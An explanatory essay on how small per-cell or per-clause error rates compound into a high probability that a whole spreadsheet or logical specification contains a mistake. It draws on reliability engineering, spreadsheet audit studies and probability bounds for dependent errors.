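# How small error rates per cell or clause compound into the probability that a whole spreadsheet or specification is wrong

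## How does a small error rate become near-certain error?

In error compounding, small chances of error in the parts of a document combine into a large chance that the document contains a mistake. If someone who is careful by most standards writes 300 formulas, each with an independent 2% chance of error, the chance that all 300 are right is about one in 430. Missile engineers used this arithmetic in the early 1950s to explain why machines with good parts kept failing. Researchers on spreadsheet errors later used it to argue that nearly all large spreadsheets contain mistakes. It can also be applied to a formal specification, a set of statements in logic saying what a system may and may not do.

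An *element* is the unit in which one counts errors, and an *artifact* is the finished whole. The element might be a line of code in a program, or a cell or, more narrowly, a formula in a spreadsheet. Someone who writes a formula for January's profit and copies it across to December has filled twelve cells but thought about the calculation once. The January formula is a *root formula*, one that a person writes afresh instead of copying from another cell. If it is wrong, its eleven copies are probably wrong too, so it is usually better to count root formulas than cells. The two counts can differ greatly. *Correctness is not enough* (Pryor, 2008) lists a spreadsheet with 67,013 formula cells and only 351 distinct formulas.

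In a specification, each element is a *clause*, one separately written requirement, and "and" joins the clauses. Here is a three-clause specification for an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein.

| In plain words | In temporal logic |
| --- | --- |
| The pump never runs while its door is open. | G not (running and open) |
| Whenever the reservoir is empty, an alarm sounds sooner or later. | G (empty → F alarm) |
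| Once the pump has locked, it stays locked until a nurse resets it. | G (locked → (locked W reset)) |

Temporal logic is a notation for describing how a system's state changes over time. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or later". "a W b" means that a stays true until b is true, or forever if b never is. A pump meets the specification only if it satisfies all three clauses.

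A clause can be grammatical and still be wrong. Temporal logic has another operator, U, which is like W except that b must happen eventually. An author who used U in the clause about locking would have required a nurse to reset every locked pump eventually, so a pump that locked and was scrapped without being reset would violate the specification. This kind of error is called a *misformalisation*, a formal statement that is well formed but does not express what its author meant.

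### The formula and its assumptions

Call the probability that a given element is wrong p, the *per-element error rate*. (For spreadsheets the usual name is the cell error rate.) The element is then right with probability 1 − p. At a p of 2%, one clause is right 98% of the time, two clauses are both right 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.0% of the time, and all three pump clauses are right 94.1% of the time. Every further clause multiplies the figure by 0.98 again, so n elements are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. Either all the elements are right or at least one is wrong, and the two probabilities must add up to 1. Hence:

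probability that at least one element is wrong = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The *whole-artifact error probability* is one minus the probability that every clause is right. Simply adding the 2% error rate for each clause would count cases with several wrong clauses more than once. For three clauses the sum is 6%, close to the true 5.9%, but for 300 clauses it is 600%, which is impossible for a probability.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only under *independence*, the assumption that an error in one element does not change the probability of an error in another. An author who has misunderstood W will probably misuse it in every clause where it appears, so those errors are not independent. Raising a single number to the power n also assumes *uniformity*, meaning that every element in every artifact has the same error rate. If the rates differ between elements, the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 −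 pₙ) gives the probability that there are no errors, but usually nobody knows all the rates.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the chance that at least one element is wrong, whatever the consequences. Reading it as the chance that a spreadsheet gives a wrong answer, or that a specification permits something it should forbid, also assumes that one wrong element makes the whole artifact wrong. Raymond Panko, a business-school professor at the University of Hawaii who has gathered much of the evidence on spreadsheet errors, defends this assumption for spreadsheets. Panko (2008), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, argues that a spelling mistake in a letter rarely matters, but a mistake almost anywhere in a spreadsheet makes the bottom line wrong. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, takes n to be the number of cells in "cascades", chains of calculation in which each cell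 feeds the next. That seems to me the right n if one cares about the bottom line, because an error in a cell that feeds nothing cannot reach it.

### How quickly the probability rises

When p is small, 1 − p is nearly e^(−p), so the formula is close to 1 − e^(−np). This approximation is always slightly low. For 10 elements at 5% it gives 39.3%, against an exact 40.1%. The probability of at least one error therefore depends almost entirely on the product np. Fifty elements at 2% and a thousand at 0.1% both have an np of 1, and their exact probabilities are 63.6% and 63.2%.

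The approximation also gives the length at which an error becomes more likely than not. Setting e^(−np) equal to one half gives n = ln 2 / p, or about 0.69/p. The table lists exact values, with this length in the last column.

| Per-element error rate | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 300 | n = 1,000 | Error more likely than not from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% | 693 elements |
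| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 39.4% | 77.8% | 99.3% | 139 elements |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 95.1% | over 99.9% | 69 elements |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 35 elements |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 elements |

At a 1% error rate per formula, the model predicts that ten formulas will all be correct about nine times in ten. The alarming figures require both a long artifact and an error rate of around 1% or more. In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko estimates that most large spreadsheets will contain errors unless developers reduce their error rate to about one in 10,000 cells. At that rate, a spreadsheet of roughly 6,900 cells has an even chance of containing an error, so the estimate fits the formula if "large" means several thousand cells that each carry their own risk.

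### Six expected errors, and a 99.8% chance of at least one

If each clause in a 300-clause specification has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong clause is 1 − 0.98^300, or 99.8%. On average, such a specification will have 300 × 0.02 = 6 wrong clauses. The standard deviation is about 2.4, so anything from three to nine errors would be unremarkable.

The expected number of errors is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one error. A specification of 50 clauses with a 2% error rate per clause has one expected error, yet 36% of such specifications would have none. For long specifications, the probability stops being informative. Doubling the running example to 600 clauses moves the probability of an error from 99.8% to 99.9995%, while the expected number of errors to find and fix doubles from 6 to 12. Averages add up whether or not errors tend to occur together,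 so the expected number of 6 does not depend on independence, but the 99.8% does.

### From missile parts to spreadsheets

In engineering, a system's *reliability* is the chance that everything in it works. Under *Lusser's law*, named after the German engineer Robert Lusser, it equals the product of the reliabilities of the parts. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) gives the usual origin story. The first ten V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War all failed, blowing up on the launching pad or falling into the English Channel, even though their builders had taken great care over the parts. Lusser was brought in as a consultant and quickly derived the product law for systems that work only if every component works. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) instead names Eric Pieruschka as the originator. He reasoned that if one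 element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)^n. Lusser's product does not require the elements to be identical.

Both accounts mistakenly place the V-1 under Wernher von Braun, who led the rival V-2 rocket. Lusser was one of the V-1's designers. He developed the theory further in the United States in the 1950s and concluded that von Braun's hopes of reaching the Moon were doomed because a spacecraft would need too many parts. Apollo 11 landed there six months after Lusser died. The multiplication was sound, but an accurate forecast also needs the right value of p and must count only the parts whose failure would make the whole system fail.

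In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, Carhart (1952) calculates that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time. "In series" means that the missile fails if any one component fails. Carhart contrasts this with piloted aircraft, which have standby equipment and a copilot. If a guidance system fails one time in four, adding an identical backup reduces failures to one time in sixteen. Carhart also calculates how often each component can fail if the whole missile is to fail no more than 5% of the time. If the missile has five components, each can fail 1% of the time, but if it has 50, each can fail only 0.1% of the time.

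By Carhart's figures, the V-2 had about 30,000 parts and worked 75 or 80% of the time by the end of the war. If every part had been essential, the formula would put the average failure rate at roughly one part in 100,000. So an artifact with a very large n can still be reliable if its error rate per part is low enough. In this model, spreadsheets and specifications are so likely to contain errors because people write them, and Panko puts human error rates for simple but nontrivial mental work, such as writing a line of code, at 1 to 5%.

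The formula came to spreadsheet research from psychology, where it was used to calculate the probability of success rather than error. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) asked whether groups solve puzzles better than individuals because the members help one another, or only because a group is more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle alone. If one person succeeds with probability P, a group of k contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − P)^k. In the older experiment they re-examined, 3 of 21 individuals solved a river-crossing puzzle. The formula therefore predicts that 46% of groups of four will succeed, and 3 of 5 groups did, which is close enough for so small a sample. On a second puzzle, no individual succeeded but 3 of 5 groups did, so Lorge and Solomon rejected the model for that puzzle.

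Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, cites their article for the formula and replaces people with cells and solutions with errors. Louise Pryor, who reviewed spreadsheets professionally, applied it to six she had recently seen. If 1% of distinct formulas are wrong, the five spreadsheets that relied mainly on formulas, with between 164 and 351 distinct ones each, have an 81% to 97% chance of containing an error. (The text of the paper gives the lower figure as 78%, which is right for 150 formulas.) The sixth had only 37 distinct formulas and a 31% chance of error, but it relied on macros, small programs attached to the spreadsheet, which the count leaves out.

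Pryor saw two weaknesses in the exercise. First, published cell error rates ranged from 0.38% to 21%, and it was often unclear whether they were percentages of all cells, of formula cells or of distinct formulas. For the spreadsheet with 351 distinct formulas, a 1% rate gives 3.5 expected errors if it applies to distinct formulas, but 670 if it applies to all formula cells. Second, Pryor could not easily check the predictions against the six spreadsheets, because a reviewer needs to know what a spreadsheet was supposed to calculate before calling it wrong, and most had no specification. Testing the predictions therefore requires audits of other spreadsheets.

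### Guesses of 15 to 20%

If C is the probability that a formula is correct, the chance of at least one error in a spreadsheet with N root formulas is 1 − C^N. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) misstates this in one sentence, which calls C the error rate and gives the probability of an error as approximately C^N. With an error rate of 5% and 100 formulas, that would be about 10^(−130). An earlier table in the paper shows that C is accuracy, with values of 95% to 98%. At 95% accuracy, the chance that all 100 formulas are correct is C^N, or 0.6%, so the chance of at least one error is 99.4%. The paper's table of results uses the correct formula.

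In the same passage, Panko says that many people, given an error rate of 5% per formula, put the chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet at only 15% or 20%. He cites no source for those numbers. Those estimates would be about right for a spreadsheet with three or four formulas.

Panko's experiments on overconfidence do support the general point. In the first, 35 students each built a two-year income statement alone and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. The average estimate was 18%, but 86% of them had made one. That gap could come from students overrating their own care. The second experiment, which yielded usable results from 55 students, suggests that they also underestimated how errors compound. Panko asked them for the chance of an error in a single cell, and the average answer was 12.5%. The model solutions for the two tasks used 42 and 25 cells, so at that rate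 the chances of at least one error were 99.6% and 96.5%. Yet the students' average estimate for the whole spreadsheet was 49% before they started and 38% after they finished.

The guess of 12.5% was, if anything, far too high. Earlier students had got the longer task wrong 80% of the time and the shorter one 40% of the time, which the formula converts to about 3.8% and 2% per cell. So these students overestimated the risk in each cell several times over, but on the longer task they still underestimated the risk of an error in the whole spreadsheet, even the half whom Panko had told about the 80%. I read this more as a failure to compound the risk across cells than as overconfidence. Panko also mentions a 1996 experiment by Reithel and colleagues with a similar result, in which people who looked over spreadsheets of different lengths were most confident in the long, neatly formatted one.

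## Does the prediction match real spreadsheets?

In a laboratory, researchers can ask people to build a spreadsheet for a word problem with a known answer, then find every error. By 2000 Panko had gathered such experiments covering about a thousand people and 1,170 spreadsheets. Of those spreadsheets, 51% contained an error, although most were only 25 to 50 cells long. The cell error rates were at least 1 to 2%. The formula gives 22% for 25 cells at 1% and 64% for 50 cells at 2%, so the observed 51% is roughly consistent with it.

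A later average fits less well. In 2016 Panko reported a mean cell error rate of 3.9% for 967 people working alone in 14 laboratory studies. At that rate, 63 to 86% of spreadsheets with 25 to 50 cells should contain an error. But the formula need not hold for an average over many different tasks. Two experiments in the 2000 collection, with rates of 9.3% and 21%, also counted mistakes before people could correct them. Any average that includes such rates is too high for finished spreadsheets.

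It is safer to look at one task at a time. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko had 72 business students work out a bid for building a wall, a task he chose because it needs little special knowledge. They made 0.4 errors per spreadsheet and got 1.7% of cells wrong, which implies about 24 cells per spreadsheet. If errors were independent, about 33% of the spreadsheets would contain at least one. The actual figure was 38%, and with only 72 students, chance could easily explain the difference. Three later groups did the same task. The formula predicts errors in 41% of spreadsheets by undergraduates (the actual figure was 35%), 40% by inexperienced MBA students (actual 35%) and 23% by experienced MBA students (actual 24%).

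The agreement is good, but this is a weak test of the formula. Each group's error rate comes from the same spreadsheets as the result it is used to predict, so the comparison tests only the compounding step. With an average of 0.4 errors per spreadsheet, at most 40% of spreadsheets can contain an error, however the errors are distributed. A stronger test needs spreadsheets with several expected errors each, which are found mostly in offices.

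### Audits of spreadsheets in use

Panko puts the share of working spreadsheets that contain errors at 94%, based on six sets of audits covering 85 spreadsheets. Panko considers this consistent with the formula, which gives a 63 to 99% chance of at least one error in 100 cells at error rates of 1 to 5% per cell.

Panko's collection from 2000 had a much lower overall figure, 24% of 367 spreadsheets. Much of the difference comes from 273 spreadsheets that British tax auditors had examined by 1992. They reported errors in 11%, counting only those large enough to require more tax. Definitions also vary among the audits behind the 94% figure. Coopers and Lybrand counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if it was off by at least 5%, while KPMG counted "major errors". Consultants who audit spreadsheets told Panko in 2003 that about 5% had serious errors. The share of spreadsheets "with errors" therefore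 depends heavily on what the auditor means by an error and how hard the auditor looks.

The same literature produced a widely quoted average cell error rate of 5.2%. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, traced it to only 43 spreadsheets. Thirty of them were project-finance models that Lawrence and Lee had described. The 6.9% reported for those models was the share of distinct formulas about which auditors raised "issues" on first seeing a model, not an error rate, and developers then revised each model six times on average before it was complete. Without those 30, the average for the other 13 spreadsheets is 1.3%. Most of the remaining sources gave little or no information about how errors were defined or found.

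Lawrence and Lee's 30 models also make up more than a third of Panko's 85 spreadsheets. Excluding them from that sample lowers the 94% only to 91%.

### Fifty workbooks

To get better numbers, the same three researchers, from Dartmouth College, collected 50 workbooks for their own audit, *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009). (A workbook is one spreadsheet file, which may contain many sheets.) The workbooks came from consulting companies, a bank, a college, an energy company, a state agency, business-school contacts and software companies' websites. The sample was not random. The researchers asked for important, finished spreadsheets and dropped very small ones and some with complex macros or broken links.

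The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training. They followed an 11-step protocol that began with running two programs. XL Analyst looks for warning signs such as formulas that mix typed numbers with cell references. Spreadsheet Professional runs 25 tests and maps which formulas in each sheet are copies, so that a cell that breaks the pattern stands out. The auditor transferred the results to a record sheet, noted each sheet's purpose and functions, and followed up the warnings and the maps. Next the auditor read every formula not yet checked, varied the inputs to expose further errors, and finally rated the workbook's design and logged the time. Senior researchers then reviewed each audit and decided which of the reported errors to keep.

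The auditors had no access to the people who built the workbooks, so they sometimes let a suspicious formula pass because they could not be sure it was wrong.

The researchers counted both error instances and error cells. An *error instance* is one mistake, however many cells it occupies. If someone writes a SUM formula with the wrong range and copies it into three more cells, that is one instance and four error cells. Among 270,722 formulas, the auditors found 483 instances in 4,855 cells, so 1.79% of formula cells were wrong. Three of the 50 workbooks had no errors.

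More than a third of the instances were numbers typed directly into formulas. This is usually bad practice rather than a mistake, but it is a mistake if, for example, a sheet lists inflation as 4% and a formula uses 3.5%. When the researchers counted only wrong results, 281 instances in 2,353 cells (0.87% of formula cells) remained, and seven workbooks had none.

Error rates varied widely between workbooks. On the broader count, 46% of workbooks had rates below 2%, but several were above 10% and one reached 28%. On the stricter count, the highest rate was 17%. Powell and colleagues saw this as evidence against the accepted view that the error rate is about the same everywhere. But copied mistakes could explain some of the variation. In a workbook with 25 formulas, the size of the smallest one, a mistake copied into seven cells would give a rate of 28%.

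### Seven clean workbooks, against a prediction of 0.2

The 281 wrong-result instances average 5.62 per workbook. If mistakes were independent and every workbook were equally exposed to them, the probability that a workbook had none would be e^(−5.62), or 0.36%. The expected number of clean workbooks among the 50 would then be about 0.2, but seven were clean. On the broader count, the formula predicts 0.003 clean workbooks, but the auditors found three.

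Differences in workbook size could explain the discrepancy. The average workbook had 5,414 formulas, but *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) gives a median of only 1,294 and a maximum of more than 63,000. If every formula carries the same risk of a wrong-result instance, about one in 960, a workbook of median size has 1.34 expected instances and a 26% chance of having none. Each of the 25 smaller workbooks has at least that chance, so the expected number of clean workbooks among them alone is at least 6.5, which removes the discrepancy.

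A constant risk per formula cell fits the rest of the data badly. On the broader count, it predicts about 114 instances in the largest workbook, but no workbook had more than 65. It predicts 2.3 instances in a workbook of median size, yet the median among the 47 workbooks with errors was 7. The likely reason is that the largest workbooks consist mostly of copied formulas, which increase the size without adding many new chances for error. Differences in size must explain part of the excess of clean workbooks, but measuring size by formula cells exaggerates those differences.

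Another reply is that auditors miss errors, so some of the seven workbooks were not clean. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, suspect that this audit missed many. They note that the auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours per workbook, and that software inspectors become much less reliable above 100 to 200 lines an hour. This worry seems overstated for a typical workbook. The median number of distinct formulas was 105 by one program's count and 193 by the other's, or roughly 30 to 60 an hour over 3.25 hours.

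Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an auditor who cannot ask what a spreadsheet is for will struggle to notice that its author misunderstood the problem. In Aurigemma and Panko's sample of student spreadsheets, 84% of the errors were of this kind, where the student had the wrong formula in mind before typing anything. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that their procedures almost certainly underestimate the error rate.

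Missed errors would mean that fewer than seven workbooks were clean, which supports the claim that nearly all large spreadsheets contain mistakes. But missed errors alone cannot explain why the auditors found nothing in seven workbooks. If auditors overlook half of all errors at random, the true average is about 11 per workbook, but the errors they find still average 5.62 and are still independent. The formula still predicts only 0.2 workbooks in which they find nothing. To get seven this way, the auditors would have to find most of the errors in some workbooks and hardly any in others.

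A second audit, reported in Powell, Lawson and Baker's *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007), covered five workbooks from each of five organisations. Two researchers examined each workbook separately, then combined their lists of suspected errors and discussed them with its developer. Of 381 issues, 117 proved to be errors, an average of 4.68 per workbook. If all 25 workbooks were equally prone to errors, the formula would again predict about 0.2 without any, but nine had none. Only 11 of the 25 had an error that changed a number.

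The clean workbooks were clustered by organisation. All five from one small consulting company were clean, while another organisation supplied two clean workbooks and two with 22 and 44 errors. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, asked whether luck could explain the consulting company's result. Of the 20 workbooks from the other organisations, 4 were clean, and at that rate five out of five would be clean about once in 3,000 tries. (Croll uses 25% instead of 20%, which gives once in 1,000.) Croll singled out this company after seeing the results, and any of the five organisations might have stood out, but multiplying the probability by five to allow for this still leaves it well under 1%. The company may have built smaller workbooks, since those from the two biggest organisations included some that the auditors called "astonishingly large and complex". It may also have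 made fewer mistakes per formula. A model in which error rates vary between authors would predict more clean workbooks than one that gives every author the same average rate.

Errors can also cluster within a single spreadsheet. Powell and colleagues describe an inspection of a large budgeting spreadsheet at the telephone company NYNEX that found 45 errors, all in 5 of its 19 modules. If the modules were equal in size and the errors independent, we would expect about two modules to have no errors, but 14 had none.

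### Cells, instances or root formulas

These studies count errors differently. Laboratory researchers usually count an error only in the cell where it starts, and Aurigemma and Panko counted a mistake once even if it appeared in both years of a forecast. The 1.79% error rate from the 50 workbooks includes every copy of an error. By the laboratory convention, those workbooks had 483 errors in 270,722 formulas, or 0.18%, about a tenth as many.

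Neither number belongs in the compounding calculation, because both treat every copied formula as a separate element. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) counts each formula and its adjacent copies as a single "unique formula", because its statistical model requires independent errors. This count still depends on the layout. In the paper's example, a row contains a formula, a copy beside it and another copy after a gap, which makes three formula cells, two unique formulas and one root formula.

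The medians from the 50 workbooks give a rough estimate of the rate of wrong results per distinct formula. Of all instances, 58% were wrong results, so a workbook with the median of 7 instances would have about 4. Dividing 4 by 193 or 105 distinct formulas gives a rate of about 2% or 4%. The table applies each way of counting to a workbook of median size.

| What one counts (wrong results only) | Error rate | Number of elements | Predicted chance of at least one error |
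| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong cells, per formula cell | 0.87% | 1,294 | over 99.9% |
| Separate mistakes, per formula cell | 0.10% | 1,294 | 74% |
| Separate mistakes, per distinct formula | 2.1% or 3.9% | 193 or 105 | 98% |

The last row is the most defensible, though dividing one median by another is crude and the auditors surely missed some errors. It is also the most relevant to specifications, because an author has to think about each clause afresh, as with a root formula. The right comparison for the 2% per clause in the running example is therefore this row's 2 to 4%, not the 0.87% or 1.79% per cell.

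### How much 94% can confirm

Three of the 50 workbooks were clean, so 94% contained errors, which matches Panko's figure. Yet their cell error rate was about a third of the 5.2% that people used to quote with Panko's 94%. When the share of workbooks with errors is this close to 100%, it barely changes with the cell error rate p, so it is poor evidence for any particular value of p. If workbooks are equal in size and errors are independent, 94% corresponds to 2.8 expected errors per workbook, which could mean 280 formulas with a 1% error rate or 55 with a 5% rate.

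The audits do rule out very low error rates. If only one distinct formula in 10,000 were wrong, about 2% of workbooks with 193 distinct formulas would contain an error. So the audits support the practical warning that a large spreadsheet probably contains a mistake, at least if one counts mistakes that don't affect the results.

The audit results do not support the assumption that errors are independent. In the audit of 50 workbooks, 94% contained errors, and the average was 9.7 error instances per workbook. If errors were independent and evenly spread, the 94% figure would imply an average of only 2.8. With an average of 9.7, almost certainly none of the workbooks would have been free of errors.

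## What if errors are not independent?

Dependence between errors does not change the expected number of errors, because averages add up whether or not the errors are related. A hundred specifications of 300 clauses each, with a 2% error rate per clause, will contain 600 wrong clauses on average. Dependence affects how the errors are spread across the specifications, and so how many specifications have none.

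### Anywhere from 2% to 100%

Suppose we know the error rate of each clause but nothing about how the errors are related. The chance of at least one error then lies between two limits, which go back to George Boole in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet in 1935:

largest single pᵢ ≤ probability of at least one error ≤ the smaller of 1 and p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The lower limit holds because a specification contains an error whenever its most error-prone clause is wrong. The upper limit holds because adding the rates counts a specification once for each wrong clause, so the sum is never less than the chance of an error. In the running example, the largest rate is 2% and the rates sum to 6 (600%), so the chance of an error could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

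Both limits are attainable. The lower one occurs if an author generates all 300 clauses from one template, gets the template wrong 2% of the time and makes no other mistakes. Each clause then has a 2% chance of being wrong, but 98% of the specifications are clean and in the other 2% every clause is wrong. The upper one occurs if every specification has exactly six wrong clauses in random positions. Each clause still has a 6/300 = 2% chance of being wrong, but no specification is clean.

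If errors are not independent, the main concern is that the formula exaggerates the risk, because its answer can be many times the lower limit but is never far below the upper one. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) cites a theorem that the highest probability any kind of dependence can produce is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the probability under independence. The ratio comes closest to 1.58 when there is about one expected error. With 50 clauses that each have a 2% chance of error, independence gives 63.6% and the upper limit is 100%. By contrast, the formula can exceed the lower limit by a factor of almost n. For the running example it gives 99.8%, about 50 times the lower limit.

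Checking that errors are independent between every pair of clauses isn't enough to justify the formula. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives the maximum probability of at least one event when every pair of events is independent but larger groups need not be. For n clauses with the same error rate p, this maximum is np − (n − 1)p², or 1 if that is smaller. With 50 clauses at 2%, it is 98.0%, only slightly below the 100% that arbitrary dependence allows.

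### Errors that occur together

When errors tend to occur together, which is called positive dependence, more artifacts are error-free than the formula predicts. The spreadsheet audits showed this pattern. *ComplexIF* (2026) found it in language models given several instructions at once, which followed all of them more often than they would have if errors were independent.

Mathematicians at Boeing's research laboratories found a condition under which this must happen. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, wanted to estimate the reliability of systems whose parts fail and get repaired. They called a set of variables *associated* if any two quantities that never fall when the variables rise have a covariance of at least zero. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together.) Their general treatment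 followed in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). For clauses with associated errors, it implies:

probability that no clause is wrong ≥ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the variables that mark wrong clauses are associated, so are the variables that mark right ones. Making another clause right can't make "clause 1 is right" or "clauses 2 to n are all right" false, so association implies that the covariance of these two events is at least zero. The probability that both hold is therefore at least the product of their separate probabilities. Splitting off clause 2 in the same way, then clause 3 and so on, shows that the probability that all n clauses are right is at least the product of the probabilities that each one is right.

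Nobody could check the definition directly, since it covers every possible pair of such quantities. But Esary and colleagues also proved that independent variables are associated, and that any quantities that never fall as associated variables rise are associated too. Suppose the errors come from independent mishaps, such as the author misunderstanding an operator, defining a term wrongly, or typing the wrong name in clause 17. If a mishap can make clauses wrong but never make one right, the errors are associated, no matter how many clauses each mishap affects or how much the mishaps overlap. The chance of at least one error is then at most 1 − (1 − p)^n.

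The condition fails if mistakes can cancel. An author might swap two sensor names in a definition, then accidentally swap them again in a clause, making that clause correct. A correlation of zero or more between every pair of clauses is also not enough. In Ramachandra and Natarajan's extreme case of 50 clauses, every pair is uncorrelated, yet errors are more common than the formula predicts.

### One misconception, ten wrong clauses

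Suppose the 300 clauses fall into 30 groups of ten, and each group depends on one idea that the author gets wrong 2% of the time. A wrong idea makes all ten of its clauses wrong, and there are no other errors. Each clause still has a 2% error rate, but there are 30 independent chances of error rather than 300. The probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, instead of 99.8%.

The expected number of wrong clauses is still 6, because each specification has an average of 0.6 misconceptions, and each misconception makes ten clauses wrong. But more than half of specifications have no wrong clauses, and the rest have at least ten. The standard deviation rises from 2.4 to 7.7. The table shows the same calculation for other group sizes.

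| Clauses that go wrong together | Independent groups | Chance of at least one error | Average number of wrong clauses, if there are any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 99.8% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 150 | 95.2% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 60 | 70.2% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 45.5% | 13.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 18.3% | 32.8 |
| 300 | 1 | 2.0% | 300 |

The 45% figure assumes there are no isolated errors. Suppose half the risk comes from misconceptions and half from slips in single clauses. Each group then has a 1% chance of a misconception, and each clause has a separate 1% chance of a slip. An error-free specification has to avoid 30 possible misconceptions and 300 possible slips, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^330, or 96%. The slips alone would give 95%. Common causes therefore substantially lower the figure only if they account for nearly all the errors.

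### What could spoil ten clauses at once?

A misread operator is one possibility. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) tested students and researchers on temporal logic. They distinguish mistakes, which might be slips of the hand, from misconceptions, which are wrong ideas about the subject. One common misconception was to read U as W, and so to think that "a U b" allows b never to happen. When asked to put formulas into English, about half of 57 students did this, as did 9 of 11 students in a later round of interviews. Two of 29 researchers did too, although each researcher saw only some of the questions. An author with this misconception could easily use U in the infusion pump's locking clause and in every clause like it.

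When people wrote formulas themselves, the most common error was to leave out G, the operator for "always". Without G, the pump's first clause applies only at the first moment, and the pump may run with its door open at any time after that. All three pump clauses begin with G, so an author who thought "always" was implied would get all three wrong. In a long specification, a misconception this basic could affect far more than ten clauses. It would also be easier to notice, because it would show up in nearly every clause.

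Clauses can also share a wrong definition. Suppose a specification defines "running" as the pump's motor drawing more than a certain current, and the threshold is too high to detect a slow infusion. Every clause that mentions "running" then fails to cover slow infusions, even if its logic is correct. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) describes a similar problem in text written by language models, where writing the wrong number of sentences violates every instruction that depends on the sentence count.

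The third possibility is a copied template, for which spreadsheets provide good evidence. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir, 2008) reports an audit of 78 sheets in the accounting department of an international company. The auditor worked alongside the people who had built the sheets and counted an error only if its author confirmed it. The researchers grouped identical wrong formulas into a single "error class" and found 109 classes covering 1,832 wrong cells, about 17 cells per class. Sixteen of the classes, all fixed numbers entered where a formula belonged, accounted for 1,222 of the wrong cells. Most of the errors were latent, and only 241 cells produced a wrong value at the time.

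About 30 of the 78 sheets were clean. The sheets averaged 23 wrong cells each, so if those errors were independent and evenly spread, practically no sheet would be clean. Counting error classes instead gives an average of 1.4 per sheet, which predicts about 19 clean sheets. That is much closer to 30 but still too low. Uneven spread could explain some of the remaining difference, because one workbook, still under construction, contained 83 of the 109 classes.

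Copying also makes errors harder to remove. Clermont and colleagues point out that a copied cell keeps no record of where it came from, so someone who corrects one copy leaves the others wrong. An author who pasted a faulty clause ten times and later corrected one copy would have the same problem.

### When one error makes others less likely

Errors can also be negatively dependent, meaning that an error in one clause makes errors in others less likely. This can happen if an author learns of a mistake in clause 12 and writes the later clauses more carefully. In *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983) define a counterpart to association for such cases and show that the inequality reverses, so the chance that everything is right is at most the product of the separate chances. One of their examples is sampling without replacement, which describes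 the specifications that always have six wrong clauses in random positions. Negative dependence hardly matters in the running example, because it could only raise the chance of an error from 99.8% to 100%.

When finding one error prompts a search for others, the errors left in the finished specification can be positively dependent, although one might expect negative dependence. Suppose each specification has 300 clauses, each with a 2% chance of error. A reviewer notices each error with probability 20%, and noticing even one leads to a search that fixes them all. About 70% of specifications get searched and end up clean. The others keep all their errors, 4.8 on average, so the overall error rate falls to about 0.48% per clause. By the product formula, roughly three quarters of specifications would contain an error at that rate, but only 30% do, because the remaining errors are concentrated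 in the specifications where the reviewer noticed nothing.

### Dependence among a few neighbours

Some dependence is almost harmless. The approximation 1 − e^(−np) came from assuming that errors are independent and rare, but it can also work when each error is related to only a few others. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990), in *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*, give a limit on how far off it can be. Give each clause a neighbourhood, consisting of itself and the clauses whose errors are related to its own. If a clause's errors are independent of everything outside its neighbourhood, then

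|probability of no errors − e^(−λ)| ≤ (b₁ + b₂) × (1 − e^(−λ))/λ

where λ is the expected number of errors. To get b₁, take every clause i and every clause j in its neighbourhood, including i itself, and add up the products pᵢpⱼ. To get b₂, add up the probabilities that i and j are both wrong, this time leaving out the cases where j is i.

Suppose the 300 clauses come in 150 pairs, such as a rule for starting the pump and a rule for stopping it, and an error in one clause raises the chance of an error in the other from 2% to 4%. Then b₁ = 300 × 2 × 0.02² = 0.24 and b₂ = 300 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.24. With λ = 6, the right-hand side is 0.08, so the chance of at least one error is at least about 92%.

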